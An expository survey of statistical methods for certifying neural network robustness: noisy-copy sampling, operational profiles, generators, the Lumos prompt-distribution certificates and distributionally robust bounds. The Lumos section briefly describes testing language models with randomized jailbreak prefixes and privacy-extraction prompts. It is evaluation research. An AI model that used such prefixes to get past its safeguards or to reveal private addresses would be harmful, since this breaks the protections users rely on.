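For most runs, the local check was projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that moves an image in many small steps towards a different class. These runs used ε = 10⁻⁴ and 989,534 draws, so each original image appeared about 82 times for MNIST and 99 times for CIFAR-10. The other runs used auto_LiRPA, a formal verifier that can understate the true radius but never overstates it. auto_LiRPA is slower, so Blohm and colleagues relaxed ε to 2.5 × 10⁻³ and p_min to 0.05, which reduced the number of draws to 31,635. In this setting, using each of the 12,000 MNIST images once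 would have given a bound of about 12%, compared with the 5% claimed for the noisy copies.

The method can be run on networks that are far too large for existing methods that formally prove global robustness. For example, a run on the adversarially trained VGG11 took about five hours on a single desktop machine.

They then compared each curve with the test images in two ways. At every threshold, they computed the share of sufficiently confident test images whose robustness was below the curve's value at that threshold, and checked that the highest share was at most ε/p_min. They also compared the total number of test images below the curve with the number of steps. The table gives the worst result in each group of runs.

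| Dataset and training | Network | Check | Highest conditional rate (limit) | Images below curve | Steps in curve | Consistent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | FeedForward | auto_LiRPA | 0% (5%) | 0 | 13–15 | 25 of 25 |
| MNIST, standard | ConvBig | auto_LiRPA | 0% (5%) | 0 | 5 | 15 of 15 |
| MNIST, TRADES | FeedForward | auto_LiRPA | 0.13% (5%) | 7 | 6–9 | 25 of 25 |
| MNIST, TRADES | ConvBig | auto_LiRPA | 0.34% (5%) | 44 | 3–4 | 13 of 15 |
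| MNIST, standard | FeedForward | PGD | 0.02% (1%) | 2 | 38–46 | 25 of 25 |
| MNIST, TRADES | FeedForward | PGD | 1.65% (1%) | 4 | 14–22 | 19 of 25 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | ResNet20 | PGD | 0.14% (1%) | 8 | 3 | 17 of 25 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | VGG11 | PGD | 0% (1%) | 0 | 4–5 | 25 of 25 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | ResNet20 | PGD | 0.15% (1%) | 4 | 24–42 | 25 of 25 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | VGG11 | PGD | 1.70% (1%) | 9 | 26–60 | 22 of 25 |

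Of the 230 runs, 211 were consistent with the guarantee. Blohm and colleagues call the other 19 slight violations and offer two explanations. Estimates from a finite test set vary by chance, and the noisy copies of one part of the data may differ from the true distribution. To support the second explanation, they report that five of the six violations for the FeedForward network on MNIST came from one data split, and that ResNet20 showed a similar pattern. Excluding the 50 runs in those two groups, they count 5 violations in 180 runs, or 2.8%. They consider this close to the permitted δ of 1% and conclude that the method is relatively resilient to imperfect sampling.

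The conclusion is somewhat generous. The 50 runs were excluded because of their results, and over all 230 runs the share of violations is 8.3%. The experiment was also meant to look for poor matches between noisy copies and real images, so a poor match is a strange reason to exclude a run. Repeated runs on one split use fresh noise but the same original images. If violations are concentrated in particular splits, the accuracy of the guarantee probably depends more on the 12,000 or 10,000 original images than on the number of copies.

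Blohm and colleagues also make a smaller mistake that makes the method look worse. For the auto_LiRPA runs, they allow fewer than 10 test images below the curve per step, but the limit should be 10,000 × 2.5 × 10⁻³ = 25. The two ConvBig violations seem to result from the stricter limit, since the conditional rates in that group were far below 5%. With a limit of 25, both runs would be consistent and the total would be 213.

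### What 10,000 test images can confirm

The test images are enough to detect a badly wrong curve. If a tenth of real inputs were below the curve, about 1,000 test images would be too, which is too many to attribute to chance. The largest count in the table is 44, so none of the curves was wrong on that scale.

They are much less informative about the 1% limit for the most confident predictions. When one image in a hundred reaches the threshold, only about 100 test images count. A network with a conditional failure rate of 2%, twice the limit, has a 40% chance of failing on at most one of them and passing at that threshold. A network with a rate of 0.9%, which satisfies the guarantee, has a 23% chance of failing on two or more and being recorded as a violation. The 1.65% rate for the FeedForward network came from at most four images.

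The experiments also don't show how much the noise contributed, because Blohm and colleagues added noise in every one and so have no curve from clean images for comparison. Suppose a developer builds the curve from the 12,000 clean MNIST images alone. At a threshold that 1% of inputs reach, the curve's height is the lowest robustness among about 120 images. If a new image from the same distribution reaches the threshold, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 121, so the chance that it falls below the curve is at most 1/121, or about 0.8%. On average, a curve made from the clean images would already meet the 1% limit. An unlucky sample would be a much larger risk, since the true rate would exceed 1% for about 30% of such samples. But passing a test on 10,000 images can't distinguish this curve from one that really has the strength of 989,534 independent draws.

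The same ranking argument gives a sharper test. If s draws come from D, the average share of new inputs that fall below the whole curve is at most the number of steps divided by about s. The curves for the standard ResNet20 have three steps, so with 989,534 real draws, an average of at most 0.03 images in a test set of 10,000 should fall below such a curve. The worst run had 8, and eight of the 25 runs had enough to count as violations, so for that network the noisy photographs were a poor substitute for a million real ones. The standard VGG11 had no test image below its curve in any run, so the noise does not harm every network equally.

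The developer can avoid these difficulties by using the test set differently. The program draws the curve before using any test image, so the developer can count each test image that lies below the curve as a failure and apply the exact bound from the previous section. With 2 failures in 10,000 images, as in the worst run for the standard FeedForward network under PGD, at most 0.084% of inputs lie below the curve, at 99% confidence. The bound from the theorem, ε times up to 46 steps, is as high as 0.46%. The test set therefore gives a tighter bound, without any assumptions about the noise. The developer can still use the noisy copies to propose a curve, then certify it with the 10,000 test images, counting each once.

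### When the noisy copies follow a different distribution

Blohm and colleagues acknowledge that noisy copies may not represent D perfectly, and they prove what happens to the guarantee in that case. Let D′ be the distribution that supplies the draws. The total variation distance Λ is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to the same event. If an empty corner region has a probability below ε under D′, its probability under D is below ε + Λ. If a share p_min of inputs reaches the threshold under D′, at least p_min − Λ does so under D. The bound on the conditional failure rate therefore becomes

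(ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ).

Both changes weaken the bound, and quite small distances are enough to ruin it.

| Λ | Bound with the PGD settings | Bound with the auto_LiRPA settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.0001 | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.001 | 12% | 7.1% |
| 0.003 | 44% | 12% |
| 0.005 | over 100% | 17% |

With the PGD settings, a distance of 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to 12%, and at about 0.005 or more the certificate gives no information. The auto_LiRPA settings tolerate larger distances because the guarantee they give is weaker. Drawing more noisy copies can push ε towards zero, but with Λ at 0.001 and p_min at 0.01 the bound never falls below 11%.

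Blohm and colleagues do not estimate Λ for their experiments, and they compare the test results with the limits for Λ = 0. Measured on the images themselves, the distance has its maximum value of 1, for which the theorem provides no bound. A stored image has 256 possible levels for each pixel, so D assigns probability 1 to the set of such images. Adding Gaussian noise practically never produces exactly those levels, so D′ assigns the same set a probability of essentially zero.

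### Measuring the distance in two dimensions

A defender of the method can reply that the certificate uses only the robustness and confidence of each input, and that noise altering every pixel may leave both almost unchanged. A lemma in the proof by Blohm and colleagues supports this reply. It shows that the distance between the two distributions of robustness-confidence pairs is never larger than the distance between the distributions of images, and the rest of the proof uses the smaller distance. Even that is more than the proof needs, because it compares probabilities only for corner regions and confidence thresholds. Λ can therefore stand for the largest difference on those sets alone, which could be far below 1.

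The developer still has to know how large Λ is, and can estimate part of it without new data. Running the check on the clean validation images and on their noisy copies shows how much the noise shifts the pairs, and drawing more copies makes that comparison as precise as the developer likes. But both sides of the comparison come from the same 10,000 or 12,000 images, so it cannot measure the other part of Λ, which is how far those images are from D.

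Measuring that part requires many new inputs from D. For the distribution of confidence alone, the standard tool is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error at all thresholds together. With 10,000 new images, the margin at 99% confidence is 0.016, and the PGD bound is already useless at a margin of 0.005. Reducing the margin to 0.001 would take about 2.6 million images, more than twice the 989,534 draws that the noisy copies were supposed to replace.

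Testing a single corner region, fixed in advance, takes fewer samples. If none of 10,000 new images falls in the region, its probability under D is below 0.046%, so it exceeds the region's probability under D′ by less than 0.046 percentage points. If the developer can also use 0.00046 as Λ for the threshold, the shift theorem gives a conditional failure rate of at most 5.9%. Dividing 0.046% by the 1% of inputs that reach the threshold gives a bound of 4.6% without any noisy copies.

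## Sampling from a model of the inputs

Noisy copies are draws from a very simple model of the inputs. A developer could build a better model that produces entirely new images and run the certificate on those. The developer can then draw as many i.i.d. inputs from the model as a theorem requires.

Researchers sample from a model of the inputs with two different aims. Some fit a model to data to approximate D, so any misfit carries over into the certificate. Others write down a distribution, for example as a list of prompts with a probability for each, and make their claim about that distribution. Misfit to D isn't a concern there because the distribution isn't meant to approximate D, but a user needs some other reason to care about it.

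### Operational profiles

An operational profile is a probability distribution that describes how people will use software. Software engineers have tested programs against such profiles since the 1990s, because a bug does more harm in a function that people use often than in one they rarely use. For a classifier, the operational profile is the distribution of the inputs it will receive in use.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) estimate the probability λ that a classifier mislabels a random input from the operational profile. Like tower robustness, this average differs from the failure rate p.

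They divide the input space into m small cells. If Op_i is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier mislabels, then

λ = Σ (from i = 1 to m) Op_i · λ_i.

To estimate Op_i, they fit a kernel density estimate to the data and refit it on bootstrap samples to see how much it varies. To estimate λ_i, they run the classifier on points drawn uniformly at random from the cell and count the errors. They combine the variances of these estimates to get a variance for λ. The upper confidence bound is the estimate of λ plus a multiple of its standard deviation, 1.96 for 97.5% confidence.

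Counting errors requires a correct label for every cell. Zhao and colleagues rely on the observation that, in image datasets, inputs of different classes lie at least some distance 2r apart. They make the cells smaller than r, so each should have only one correct label. A cell that contains data points takes its label from them. If the points in a cell have different labels, they assume the worst case and set λ_i to 1. For a cell without data, they run the classifier on random points from the cell and take the majority answer as correct.

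Fitting the profile does not require labels, so a developer can use raw recordings from the field. If the pattern of use changes, only the weights Op_i change, and the developer can keep the results of the robustness tests.

### The estimates on two-dimensional data

The main example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network has to classify points in a unit square. The estimated r was 0.004013, so Zhao and colleagues divided the square into 250 × 250 cells, each 0.004 wide. They repeated the exercise on two artificial datasets, one sparse and one dense. The last column below gives the bound, calculated from their formula and the variances they printed.

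| Dataset | Test error | Estimate of λ | Published 97.5% bound | Bound recomputed from the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% | 0.9% |
| Sparse | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% | 1.6% |
| Dense | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% | 0.8% |

The published bounds match the formula only if the column labelled variance contains standard deviations, or if the calculation left out a square root. A more serious problem is that the test error, which estimates the same λ if the test points come from the profile, is far above either version of the bound for the first two datasets. If λ were 0.49%, fewer than one in 100,000 test sets of 1,000 points would show an error rate of 1.8%. Zhao and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the network is robust, and describe their result as a middle point between the test error and the average error per cell.

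The labelling rule probably explains much of the gap. In an empty cell, the label is set by a vote of the network's own predictions, so a network that mislabels every point there receives a λ_i of zero. The other cells take their labels from the collected points, which are the network's training data, and its error on those was only 0.05%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the voting rule is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions.

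The confidence bound also assumes that all the Op_i are independent. The kernel in the Siemens example has a bandwidth of 0.2, or 50 cells, so an error in the estimated density affects many neighbouring cells in the same direction. Misclassifications also cluster in cells along the border between the classes. Ignoring these correlations can make the bound much too tight. Zhao and colleagues say that independence is hard to justify but keeps the calculation manageable, and they doubt that any method achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions. Counting errors on a labelled test set needs weaker assumptions, but they object that demonstrating a very low error rate this way takes a large sample.

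### From cells to learned image generators

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even two cells along each axis would divide the space of 784-pixel MNIST images into about 10²³⁶ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed the images with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. They used codes of 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. They then divided the space of codes into cells and tested only the most probable ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10.

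The estimates of λ were 3.7% for MNIST and 23.4% for CIFAR-10, compared with test errors of 2.4% and 8.5%. Zhao and colleagues left out the variances, so the image results have no confidence bound and are not certificates. They suggest testing enough cells to cover 99% of the profile and assuming the worst about the rest. This rule is sound, but it adds one percentage point to λ, so the bound could never be below 1%.

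*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a longer paper by most of the same team, uses the decoder as an image generator. The researchers encode the dataset, fit a kernel density estimate to the codes, decode each code into a clean image, and test the classifier on random perturbations of that image. Since testing every image would take too long, they pick k of them at random, with replacement, and average the results, weighting each image's result by the estimated density at its code. This produces a variance and a 97.5% bound for images as well.

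In the experiments, the MNIST estimates were much lower than the unweighted averages, their variance fluctuated as k grew, and the bound was loose. Dong and colleagues attribute this to very uneven weights. Weighting by density also counts frequency twice if the dataset already follows the profile, as they assume, because common kinds of image then appear in it more often.

The confidence bound accounts only for the random choice of the k images. Dong and colleagues assume that the errors in the fitted profile and in the individual robustness scores are negligible by comparison. The variance given by their formula shrinks towards zero as k grows, even though the dataset stays the same size, so the bound describes the n decoded images and does not account for the uncertainty about D.

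A developer can also draw random codes from the fitted density and decode them into an unlimited supply of new images. The zero-failure bound holds exactly for these images, without any cells, but it bounds the failure rate under the generator's distribution. The failure rate under D can be higher by up to Λ, as with noisy copies. A good generator may have a smaller Λ than added noise, but it may also omit some kinds of image entirely, and the developer cannot tell which from the generated images alone.

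Dong and colleagues also show where a component's failure rate would fit in a safety argument. For a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables, they trace how a misclassified object could lead to a collision. They then work back from the acceptable risk of a collision to an acceptable error rate for the classifier. They suggest human divers as the benchmark for acceptable risk, but warn that historical data on divers' performance may be lacking.

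### A probabilistic program for handwriting

A probabilistic program generates an input through a series of random choices, each of which can depend on earlier ones. The programmer decides what the choices are and how they depend on each other, then fits their probabilities to examples. For handwriting, the choices might include how many strokes a letter has, what shape each stroke has and where it starts. Such a program can go wrong in far fewer ways than a network that generates pixels, because a person who understands handwriting designed its structure.

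Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, use such a program as D. The program comes from earlier research on how people learn new characters, and it draws characters in 50 classes that imitate Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. They want the input distribution to concentrate on meaningful images, be easy to sample, and stay away from the true borders between classes. The last requirement is a decision about which images the certificate should cover, so the distribution is partly a specification as well as a fit to data. Real handwriting includes characters that could be either of two letters, and a certificate that excludes them will give a lower failure rate than a user would see.

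Li and colleagues sample N characters from the program, then M random perturbations of each one within a fixed radius. A character counts as robust at threshold t if at most a fraction t of its perturbations change the predicted class. The curve R(t) gives the share of characters that are robust at each threshold.

Li and colleagues consider thresholds as low as 10⁻¹⁵. Plain sampling is impractical for a share that small, since even a share of 10⁻¹⁰ would take about ten billion perturbations of one character to produce a single failure on average. They instead use multi-level splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. This method needs a measure of how close a perturbed image is to failing. They use the margin, the highest score the network gives to any other class minus the score of the original class. The prediction changes when the margin rises above zero.

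The computer starts with 200 random perturbations and finds the level that the top 10% of margins exceed. It keeps those 20 perturbations, copies them and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that puts the margin below the level, until it has 200 varied perturbations above the level. It then repeats the process with a new level until the level reaches zero. Each stage multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1, so a character that takes ten stages has a failure share of about 10⁻¹⁰. Li and colleagues used ten rounds of moves per stage, so ten stages take about 20,000 runs of the network.

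Splitting is still slow when there are many characters, so their algorithm, ACE, uses it on only a few. For every character, ACE also measures the mean and standard deviation of the margin over 200 perturbations, and uses a normal curve to predict how often the margin would exceed zero. It then fits a regression on the characters that have both results and uses it to correct the predictions for the others.

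Li and colleagues tested a network with high accuracy on Omniglot and ran each method 30 times. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across runs, in percentage points.

| Method | Characters (with splitting) | Time per run | R(10⁻⁵) | R(10⁻¹⁰) | R(10⁻¹⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 25 (0) | 7,357 s | 96.7% (4.5) | no result | no result |
| Splitting only | 70 (70) | 7,262 s | 94.9% (2.7) | 87.6% (3.5) | 76.4% (4.7) |
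| ACE | 100 (60) | 6,512 s | 95.3% (2.1) | 88.7% (3.2) | 76.1% (5.0) |
| ACE | 800 (60) | 6,878 s | 95.0% (0.4) | 86.4% (0.9) | 73.5% (2.8) |

The share of characters that count as robust depends heavily on the failure rate allowed. About 95% of characters fail on at most one perturbation in 100,000, but roughly a quarter fail on more than one in 10¹⁵. A random sample of perturbations would almost never find the failures of characters with failure rates between these two, although an attack might.

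Most of ACE's advantage at the higher thresholds comes from using more characters. With 70 independent characters, chance alone would make R(10⁻⁵) vary by about 2.6 points between runs. This is almost all of the 2.7 points observed with splitting, so better estimates for each character could hardly reduce the variation. A generator removes this limit because it can produce new characters with almost no computation. At 10⁻¹⁵, however, doubling the number of characters from 400 to 800 only reduced the variation from 2.9 to 2.8 points. The remaining variation probably comes from the regression, which was still fitted to only 60 splitting results.

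Li and colleagues describe ACE as a form of PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification, in which an estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. If the outcome for each of the 800 characters were known, Hoeffding's inequality would put R(t) within 5.8 points of the truth at 99% confidence. But a regression predicted the outcomes for 740 of them, and the inequality does not cover errors in those predictions. Li and colleagues judge accuracy by how little the results vary, on the grounds that all the methods are unbiased, but a regression can vary very little and still be wrong in the same direction every time. They also ran these tests only on generated characters, so the curves show how the network handles the program's handwriting, and the distance between that and real handwriting remains unmeasured.

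### Certificates over specified prompts

Language models have no obvious D to approximate, because the prompts people type differ between products and change from month to month. A group led from the University of Illinois therefore defines a distribution of prompts and certifies a model's behaviour on it. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for doing this. A Lumos program draws a random prompt, sends it to the model, and passes the response to a judge, which may be a simple text-matching rule or another model. After n repetitions, it usually computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a good response, applying the exact binomial bound from both sides.

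Most of the prompts come from graphs. Chaudhary and colleagues show how this works by rewriting three of their group's earlier certificates in the new language.

The certificate for knowledge comprehension uses PrimeKG, a medical graph with more than 100,000 nodes and 4 million links. The program picks a random drug, then a disease it treats, then a disease for which it is dangerous. It inserts the two diseases into a question about which drug treats the first and is contraindicated for the second, and adds a long context passage and several possible answers. The graph supplies the correct answer, so a text-matching rule can mark the response.

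For bias, the program sends the model two prompts that differ only in a personal attribute, such as requests to complete a sentence about a male or a female engineer. Both prompts begin with the same random prefix. The program makes this prefix by inserting extra instructions between the lines of a known jailbreak, a text written to defeat a model's safety training. Each extra instruction appears with a set probability, and their order is random. A classifier then judges whether the two responses differ in meaning. The example program draws 1,000 prefixes and computes a 95% interval. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so some differences may have nothing to do with gender, and sending the male version twice would show how often this happens.

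The third certificate covers conversations. It uses a graph of thousands of harmful questions, with links between questions that have similar meanings, and the program follows a random path of three questions. The model passes only if a judge finds all three responses safe. In a variant, the program moves closer to a harmful goal each time the model answers a question and moves away from it after each refusal.

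The case for this approach is strong. The distribution is completely known, so there is no Λ to estimate. The i.i.d. assumption holds by construction, as it does for the noise in randomized smoothing. Anyone can read the program, repeat the test with new draws or dispute the choice of prompts. Adding prompts requires only more computing time, and running the model took up 99% of that time.

The construction requires every repetition to start from the same state with fresh random numbers. The judge and other tools must keep no memory between repetitions and must not change during the test, so a provider updating one of the models halfway through a run would break this requirement. The interval also covers only what the judge reports. If the judge accepts one in twenty harmful responses, the count underestimates the true rate of harmful responses, and testing more prompts will not correct the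 error.

### Driving scenes and private email addresses

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to write new certificates for models that answer questions about images. The program picks the contents of a road scene, and a driving simulator renders the image. They tested two fairly small open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B from 2023 and Qwen2-VL-7B from 2024, on three tasks in two kinds of weather. They report drawing 200 scenes for each test. The table gives 95% intervals for the probability of a correct answer.

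| Task | Model | Clear, noon | Heavy rain, noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | LLaVA | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Right turn | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Braking | LLaVA | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Braking | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Object recognition | LLaVA | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Object recognition | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

The sample size may be wrong. Qwen2-VL scored 83.2% on right turns in clear weather, which is impossible with 200 scenes but would fit 208 correct answers out of 250. With either sample size, the drop in the score in heavy rain is far too large to be due to chance.

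The meaning of the fall is less clear. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that Qwen2-VL gives "incorrect and unsafe responses" at least 90% of the time in this test. But the road is always clear in the right-turn scenes, so the correct answer to whether a right turn is possible is always yes, and a model that answered yes to everything would score 100%. In the example they print, Qwen2-VL advises against turning because visibility is poor, which is wrong under the specification but is something a cautious passenger might also say. LLaVA's failures in the braking test are more worrying, since in at least one case it reported a clear road when a barrier was directly ahead.

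Another set of certificates concerns privacy. Chaudhary and colleagues took ten prompts that invite a model to complete a private email address from the Enron emails, a public archive of the company's correspondence, and put random jailbreak prefixes in front of them. For each of 50 prefixes per prompt, a separate verifier bounded the probability that the model would keep the address private, taking into account every response it could generate. Because these bounds are probabilities instead of passes and failures, the program combines them with a version of Bernstein's inequality, which gives a tighter result than Hoeffding's when the values vary little.

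Averaged over the ten prompts, the interval for the probability of keeping the address private was 39% to 90% for Llama-3.2 (3B) and 52% to 76% for Qwen-3 (4B). Chaudhary and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 has at least a 24% chance of revealing an address, but the 95% applies to each of the ten intervals separately, and their average does not necessarily have the same confidence. The choice of output distribution matters even more. When they drew one response per prompt with the models' default settings, the interval for both models was 94% to 99%.

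### Relevance to use

Critics can accept these intervals and still object that the guarantee concerns a distribution that somebody made up. In the braking test, for example, the programmer chooses how often a scene contains a barrier rather than an empty road. A model that never advises stopping would score 50% if half the scenes had a barrier and 90% if a tenth did. Both scores would be valid, but the model would be equally dangerous in both cases.

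Attackers cause a different problem because they do not draw prompts at random. Suppose a certificate shows that 1% of jailbreak prefixes succeed. An attacker who tries 300 random prefixes has about a 95% chance of finding one that works, and someone who searches cleverly will need fewer tries. The prefix that works best may not be in the specified set.

Chaudhary and colleagues reply that some local failures are inevitable in such a huge input space, so a useful certificate must measure how often failures occur over a stated distribution. They regard this kind of statistical guarantee as the strongest available for language models in real use. They add that non-engineers can inspect a written specification and that developers can quickly revise it when new attacks appear. Each run also records the failed prompts for developers to examine.

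This is a good defence of certificates that report high failure rates, but a weaker defence of those that report low ones. A model that fails on 90% of plausible prompts has a problem, regardless of exactly how often those prompts occur in use, and the recorded failures help to locate it. A failure rate of 0.1% on specified prompts reassures a user only if those prompts resemble the user's own, and showing that they do requires evidence from outside the program.

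Certifying each condition separately makes the gap smaller. The formula that Zhao and colleagues use for cells also works for weather, and the user can supply the weights. If Qwen2-VL answers correctly in 83.2% of clear scenes and 6.0% of scenes in heavy rain, its average for right turns is 75.5% in a town with heavy rain 10% of the time and 52.3% in one with heavy rain 40% of the time. The developer can therefore test the model once, without knowing each town's climate. This still assumes that simulated rain affects the model the same way real rain does, and checking that requires photographs of wet roads.

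## Certifying against all distributions near the data

Simulated rain may differ from real rain, and images collected last year may differ from those that arrive next year. Suppose that the 10,000 images are i.i.d. draws from D, and let Q be the distribution of the inputs the system receives in use. A simple count of failures applies in use only if Q equals D. A developer who cannot rule out a difference can state how far Q may be from D and seek a distributionally robust certificate, which bounds the failure rate for every distribution within that distance. How much this raises the bound depends on how the developer measures distance.

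### Total variation distance

If the total variation distance between D and Q is at most Λ, no event is more likely under Q than under D by more than Λ. That includes failing the local check:

p_Q ≤ p_D + Λ.

The inequality holds for any network and any local check. Blohm and colleagues apply it twice in their shift theorem, once to the failures and once to the confidence threshold.

Allowing for distributions near D weakens the bound most, in relative terms, when the certified failure rate is low. If the developer has certified a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ under D and allows Λ = 0.01, the bound on the failure rate in use is 0.0101, about a hundred times weaker. No proof could tighten this bound, because as long as the network fails on some inputs, Q could be a copy of D with 1% of the probability moved from inputs that pass to inputs that fail. The network's failure rate would then be exactly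 0.01 higher under Q than under D.

Collecting more data from D barely lowers the bound once Λ dominates the sum. With Λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, 459 clean points give a bound of 2%, 10,000 give 1.05%, and a million give 1.0005%.

Total variation does have a simple interpretation. If at most 1% of the inputs in use come from a new source and the rest come from D, then Λ is at most 0.01, however strange the new inputs are. The certificate therefore covers a case that plain counting misses, in which one input in a hundred is of a kind absent from the dataset and the network fails on all such inputs.

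The developer cannot determine Λ from a dataset without further assumptions. The empirical distribution puts all its probability on n points, and any distribution with a density gives those points probability zero, so the distance between the two is 1 for every n. The developer could compare D and Q on the failures alone, but that requires measuring the failure rate in use, which the certificate was supposed to bound. The bound is empty only when p_D + Λ reaches 1, but it is useless in practice as soon as Λ exceeds the failure rate that the user can accept.

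### Hellinger distance for black-box models

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance. If there is a list of possible inputs x, its square is

H² = 1 − Σ √(D(x) · Q(x)),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same input. The method treats the model as a black box, which means that it uses only the model's losses and no knowledge of its internal structure. The loss can be any score between zero and a fixed maximum. Weber and colleagues could therefore apply it to large networks such as EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier for ImageNet, and BERT, a language model.

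*Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems* (Weber, 2023) contrasts this guarantee about a population with local guarantees, which cover a specific input. A developer can combine the two by setting the loss to 1 when an input fails the local check and 0 when it passes.

The proof represents each distribution by the square roots of its probabilities. These form a vector of length 1, and the cosine of the angle between the vectors for D and Q is 1 − H². The angle and the failure rate under D together limit the failure rate under Q. If h is the largest Hellinger distance allowed and p is the failure rate under D, then

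p_Q ≤ p + 2(1 − h²) · h√(2 − h²) · √(p(1 − p)) + h²(2 − h²)(1 − 2p).

The right-hand side equals sin²(a + b), where sin²(a) = p and cos(b) = 1 − h² define the angles a and b. It reaches 100% when a + b is a right angle, which happens at h² = 1 − √p. The theorem applies only up to this distance.

The next table applies both distances to the developer with 10,000 clean images, whose exact bound on p is 0.046% at 99% confidence. In each row, a given share of the inputs in use is assumed to come from a new source, and the distances shown are the largest that this change can produce.

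| Share from a new source | Total variation distance | Failure bound | Hellinger distance | Failure bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.056% | 0.007 | 0.099% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.15% | 0.022 | 0.28% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.05% | 0.071 | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 10.0% | 0.227 | 11.3% |

The Hellinger bounds are somewhat weaker here because a Hellinger distance of 0.071 also allows changes other than a new source. Hellinger and total variation distances are not directly comparable. For a certified rate of 10⁻⁴, a Hellinger distance of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.058%, while a total variation distance of 0.01 gives 1.01%. The Hellinger distance is computed from square roots of probabilities, so it increases more than total variation when a rare event becomes more likely. Assuming a Hellinger distance of 0.01 is therefore much stronger than assuming a total variation distance of 0.01.

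Weber and colleagues account for the finite sample with Hoeffding's inequality and a similar bound for the variance. Their printed formula seems to omit a term. At h = 0, it bounds the true average loss by the sample average with 99% confidence, which cannot be right. To avoid this, the table uses the exact binomial bound in the formula for p. The binomial bound is also tighter when failures are rare.

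In one experiment, Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 shifted class distributions on CIFAR-10 and on Yelp reviews. They made some classes rarer, removed others and added classes the model had never seen. The certificates, computed at 99% confidence, gave valid upper and lower bounds on the errors, but there was a clear gap between the two, partly because randomly chosen shifts are unlikely to include the worst one.

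Another experiment came much closer to the limit. The training images showed the digits 0 to 4 in green and 5 to 9 in red, and the test images had the colours reversed. The classifier learned to separate the two groups by colour, so it classified the training images perfectly and failed on the reversed ones. If a tenth of the inputs have reversed colours and the classifier misclassifies all of them, its error rate is 10%. The Hellinger distance is then 0.227, and for p = 0 the formula also gives exactly 10%.

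When only the class frequencies change, developers can calculate the distance by counting the classes in their data. But the certificate doesn't use the fact that nothing else has changed. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 5% on ten equally common classes, and one class disappears. The error rate on the remaining nine can be at most 5.6%. The Hellinger distance is again 0.227, and the certificate guarantees only that the error rate is at most 27%, because it has to cover every other change of the same size. Weber and colleagues acknowledge this gap. For changes in the images themselves, they say that developers could in principle estimate the distance from unlabelled inputs, but that this is still largely an open problem in practice.

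### Wasserstein distance

Total variation and Hellinger distance do not account for how similar two images are. If a new camera adds a faint tint to every photograph, so that no new photograph exactly matches an old one, both distances are 1. The Wasserstein distance is small in this case, because it measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other, using the matching that minimizes that average. A distribution can therefore be close to a dataset in Wasserstein distance even if the two have no images in common.

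Local robustness at the data points bounds the error rate under distributions that are close to the dataset in this distance. Suppose that the network correctly classifies all 10,000 images and everything within the perturbation radius ρ of each. Let Q be a distribution obtained by moving the images an average distance w while keeping their labels. Any input that the network misclassifies must have moved further than ρ. Since the average movement is w, at most a share w/ρ can have moved that far, so the error rate under Q is at most w/ρ. This bound is trivial once w reaches ρ, and a bound of 10⁻⁴ requires w to be at most ρ/10,000.

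The use of this distance to certify neural networks goes back to Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. They square the distance that each input moves, so large movements cost more. If the average squared movement may be at most w², the worst average loss equals the smallest value, over all γ ≥ 0, of

γw² + (1/n) · Σ (from i = 1 to n) φ_γ(x_i),

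where φ_γ(x_i) is the largest value of loss(x) − γ‖x − x_i‖² over all inputs x. The number γ acts as a price for movement. Instead of searching through all distributions near the dataset, a computer can look for the most damaging change to each data point, minus the price of moving it there. Any γ gives a valid upper bound, and the best γ gives the exact worst case.

The search for the most damaging change is easy if the loss is smooth and γ is high enough, because the function being maximized then has a single peak that gradient ascent can find. Many networks use ReLU units, which have a kink at zero and make the search NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Sinha and colleagues used smoother ELU units. On MNIST, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images, so the search may have missed the true maximum for the other 2%.

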